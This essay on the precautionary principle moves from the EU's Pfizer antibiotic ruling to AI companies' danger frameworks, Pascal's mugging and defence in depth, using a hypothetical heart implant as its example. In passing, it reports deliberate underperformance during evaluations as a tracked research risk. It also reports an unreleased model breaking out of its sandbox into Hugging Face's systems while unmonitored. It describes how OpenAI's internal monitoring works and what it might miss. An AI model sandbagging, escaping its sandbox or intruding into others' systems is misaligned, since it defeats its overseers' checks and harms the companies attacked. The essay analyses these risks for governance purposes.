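Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. In 1992, governments agreed in Rio de Janeiro that "lack of full scientific certainty" was not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The European treaties mention the principle without defining it, so judges had to work out how much evidence an authority needs to act.

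The EU courts' leading ruling concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, banned it and three similar products. The ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, reach people through meat or contact, and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans, so that a related hospital medicine might stop working. Nobody had proved that this had happened to a patient, and the EU's committee on animal nutrition had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the concern.

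Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, sued, but in September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of its claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency. The press release on the ruling, listed by European Sources Online (2002), also gives the court's conditions for using the precautionary principle. Authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, or of how serious the effects would be, but they may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must first obtain a scientific assessment of how probable and how serious the harm is. The court also held that nobody can demand zero risk, since no one can prove that a substance will never do harm.

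The ministers had an identified mechanism with one doubtful step, the passage of resistance from animals to people. The court therefore decided how much doubt a described mechanism may contain, and it would not accept a guess in place of one.

A ban on the heart implant would probably fail in court if the regulator's only evidence were the speaker's warning about "a solar flare, a pandemic or something". It would probably survive if a laboratory had found that half of the test devices leak after a year in warm salt water, even if no patient had been hurt. A shared weakness with no known trigger is a harder case. Suppose engineers find that one chip, used in every implant, freezes when it receives two signals at once, but nobody knows what would send those signals. That scientific finding is more than conjecture, but the regulator would still have to give some idea of how likely the signals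 are.

A danger can be real even if it fails the court's test for when officials may act. An official who wanted to restrict CFCs in 1930 would have had only conjecture. Molina and Rowland's chemistry would probably have met the test in 1974, eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The test protects companies from bans based on guesswork, but it leaves the public exposed until somebody thinks of the mechanism.

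### How a danger gets onto a company's list

AI companies make a similar choice when they decide which dangers to test their models for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", but it decided whether to release a model by grading it in the tracked categories. Researchers could therefore look for an unknown danger, but that danger could not delay a release until someone had described it well enough to grade.

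OpenAI had chosen the four abilities as "tripwires", meaning abilities that any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine would require. Testing for them is a good way to cover some unknown mechanisms. For example, an AI can't outlast its makers unless it can keep itself running without them, whatever weapon it uses, so testing for that ability gives some warning of methods nobody has described. The tests would still miss a method that needs none of the four abilities.

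OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April of that year, set five tests for a tracked danger, drawing partly on a framework by Meta:

- **Plausible.** It must be possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Measurable.** Testers can measure the abilities that would lead to the harm.
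- **Severe.** A plausible account of the threat ends in harm on that scale.
- **Net new.** People could not already cause the same harm with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm comes at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

A danger with no described route fails the first test. It would fail the second too, because evaluators would not know what to measure. OpenAI also lists "Research Categories" for dangers that fail the tests but deserve study, such as models deliberately underperforming during evaluations. The requirements for these categories are looser, but each is still a named ability with some explanation of why it matters.

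The closest thing to an exception is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does track. OpenAI worries that a model able to do AI research by itself could create new risks faster than people can identify them. The end of this pathway is unspecified, but the risk qualifies for tracking because the start is clear and testers can measure it by checking how much research a model can do.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must also look for others. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of the kind of document the code requires, and it includes this search. But the example defines the risks as those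 that could "reasonably foreseeably" cause large-scale harm, so any risk a company adds must be one that people can foresee.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the code and a Californian law, likewise covers "foreseeable and material" risks, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people. Its one real precaution is that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. As in the Pfizer ruling, the danger has already been described, and the doubt is about how capable the model is.

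When it published that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, announced the first model to reach the framework's highest level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still assesses the three categories tracked in 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement.

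Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, after concluding that Astra might have reached that highest level and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

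However, the break-in is poor evidence for unknown mechanisms. The 2025 framework already included the risk that a model with strong hacking skills might get past its sandbox, the closed environment where engineers test it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. As with the Space Shuttle's rubber seals, the danger had been identified but misjudged, so identifying more dangers would not have helped.

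### The mugger's offer

Courts and companies could be asking for too much when the possible loss is human extinction. A regulator who simply multiplies probabilities by losses should take a precaution that costs *C* against a loss *L* of probability *p* whenever

*p* × *L* > *C*,

provided that the precaution would prevent the loss. If *L* is large enough, *p* can be almost nothing.

Philosophers call the trouble with this rule Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him many times over. Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying. But whatever tiny probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

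The implant speaker could do the same to a regulator by saying that the device will end humanity and prevent 10 million billion (10¹⁶) future lives. Even if the regulator thinks there is only one chance in a trillion (10⁻¹²) that this is true, the expected loss is 10,000 lives. The speaker has no evidence, and can double the expected loss by claiming twice as many future lives. The regulator could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but Kunreuther and Pauly think that American insurers did something like this with terrorism until the September 11 attacks in 2001.

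### Price's low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that public debate is usually too quick to dismiss possible disasters. In Price's view, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price criticises the journal *Nature* for urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and thinks that anyone who dismisses the danger carries a heavier burden of proof than those who raise it. Other fields also accept some errors to avoid worse ones. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out to be well to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

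As a rough standard, Price suggests that a technology able to end the species should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Nobody could show that a new technology meets this standard. If the safety case for the implant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the engineers would also have to show that an implant with a flawed safety case has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lethal, and they would have no data for that.

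The low bar makes more sense for deciding what to investigate, which is mostly how Price uses it. Replacing every implant for $20 billion was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was above 1 in 1,000. An inspection costing $20 million that would reliably find the fault in time is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 in a million. The amount of evidence a regulator should ask for therefore depends on the cost of the response as well as the size of the loss.

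Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection, but replies that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second point holds even for the sceptics' figures, since the median superforecaster's 0.38% is far higher than one in a trillion. But these figures are opinions, and relying on experts works best when they can say what they have seen. Price's main example is the Shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against launching in freezing weather. They knew of a mechanism, the failure of the seals, and were unsure only how likely that failure was.

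### When the unnamed dangers disagree

A second speaker, with no more evidence than the first, tells the regulator that *removing* the implants could end humanity. The speaker says that operating on seven billion people might breed an untreatable infection "or something".

Suppose the regulator puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 in a billion if the implants are kept and 1 in a billion if they are removed. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, keeping them would cause 10 million more expected deaths, so by the mugger's arithmetic the regulator should order their removal. If the two guesses were swapped, the case for forbidding removal would be equally strong. Nobody can distinguish between probabilities this small, so the choice is effectively arbitrary, despite the huge stakes the calculation assigns to it.

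Price's principle does not settle the matter either, because both speakers' claims would pass a low bar. His asymmetry depends on there being a catastrophe on only one side. In the AI debate, somebody can always answer an unspecified danger of building the technology with an unspecified danger of going without it, such as a future plague that only an advanced AI could have stopped. A court following the Pfizer ruling would set both claims aside and decide on known facts, such as how many patients would die without the device. That seems better, but it works only if the two unknown dangers are about equal.

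In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2013), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that people can use past surprises to judge how cautious to be. People cannot list the possibilities they have overlooked, but they can remember how often they overlooked something in similar situations and whether the surprise was pleasant. They can weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way in familiar settings, where surprises are rare, but in an unfamiliar setting where past surprises were mostly bad, they have a reason to avoid the actions that leave them most exposed to further bad surprises.

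Suppose a regulator has approved 20 new kinds of implant. Eight later caused a harm nobody had listed, and two brought an unlisted benefit. The regulator has also withdrawn 20 old kinds, and one of those withdrawals caused an unlisted harm. It can reasonably expect more bad surprises from approving a new implant than from withdrawing an old one, even if it can't describe any of them.

This reasoning is better than the mugger's arithmetic because the record could have come out the other way. But it justifies only as much caution as the record supports. If the eight surprises each hurt a few thousand people, they are a reason to expect another harm of about that size, but they provide very little evidence about extinction. The result also depends on which past cases the regulator treats as similar, and people probably remember a device that injured patients better than one that had an unexpected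 benefit.

### Defences that need no mechanism

Planners can avoid part of the argument by choosing precautions that would help against many causes. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three stages at which people might stop a disaster. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

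*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Invented figures of 10%, 20% and 1% for the implant give a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction. Halving any of them halves that chance, so cutting *e* from 1% to 0.5% achieves as much as cutting *c* from 10% to 5%, though the first change looks much smaller. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times with the money they have, and expect that a large enough budget will usually be best spent on all three.

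They use the term "vector" risk for a danger that reaches everyone because people carry it with them, and mention technological artefacts as a possible example. The implant fits this description. To cause extinction directly, such a danger would also have to reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. A planner can therefore greatly reduce the danger by making sure that some people have a different implant or none.

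| Arrangement, for 8 billion people | Survivors if some trigger kills every carrier of one design |
|---|---|
| One design, carried by 99.9% | 8 million |
| One design, carried by 90% | 800 million |
| Five designs, each carried by 18% | 6.56 billion |

The figures are the same whether the cause is a flare, a software update or something nobody has thought of, as long as the weakness is in the design. People without implants may still die in the disorder that follows, so a planner would also want them to have their own food, tools and doctors.

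Using five designs instead of one makes a disaster of some size more likely. If each design has a 1% chance of a lethal fault, the chance that at least one of the five fails is 4.9%. The expected number of deaths is 72 million either way, but the chance of losing all 7.2 billion carriers falls from 1% to one in 10 billion if the faults are independent. A planner therefore has a very good reason to prefer five designs if the aim is to avoid extinction, but no reason if only expected deaths matter. The benefit shrinks if all five makers buy the same battery, because one battery fault could then affect every design.

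A health service could also give the implant to 1% of the population for five years before offering it to everyone. This would expose faults that appear in ordinary use, but probably not one that only a once-in-a-century storm would trigger. Hospitals could keep enough surgeons and spare devices to replace a whole design quickly, which would help if the deaths were spread over months but not if they all happened in the same minute.

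Refuges do not protect people from a danger that is everywhere at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give as examples a burst of gamma rays from space and a poison spread through the whole atmosphere, and RAND's scenario of deliberate global heating is similar. They also warn that one disaster can disable the defences against the next. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights there that the usual taxiing routes were blocked.

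### An opponent who studies the defences

The calculation for five designs assumed that faults occur by chance, but an attacker would search for them. If a hostile government or an AI has a 50% chance of finding a lethal fault in any given design, it has about a 3% chance of finding one in all five designs. If its chance with each design is 90%, its chance with all five is 59%. Both figures would be higher if success with one design made success with the next more likely. Using five different designs may therefore give little protection against a capable attacker, even if it cuts the risk from chance faults to one in 10 billion.

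Such an enemy would also look for people without implants. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this an "agency" risk, and note that a deliberate attacker can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. For example, the attacker could attack people in refuges by some means other than the implant.

Against an opponent of this kind, planners have to rely more on prevention, especially on stopping it from gaining power. OpenAI's new monitoring is a partial example. Constantin reports that it checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything concerning, and adds about 20% to the computing needed. Engineers can notice a model stealing access without knowing what it would do with that access. But they need some idea of what suspicious activity looks like, so they might miss a method unlike anything they have seen.

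OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for all models above a certain level of ability. This is wiser than deciding case by case, because a general defence protects against unforeseen dangers only if it is in place before anyone sees a need for it. The model that broke into Hugging Face went unmonitored after someone judged that monitoring was unnecessary.
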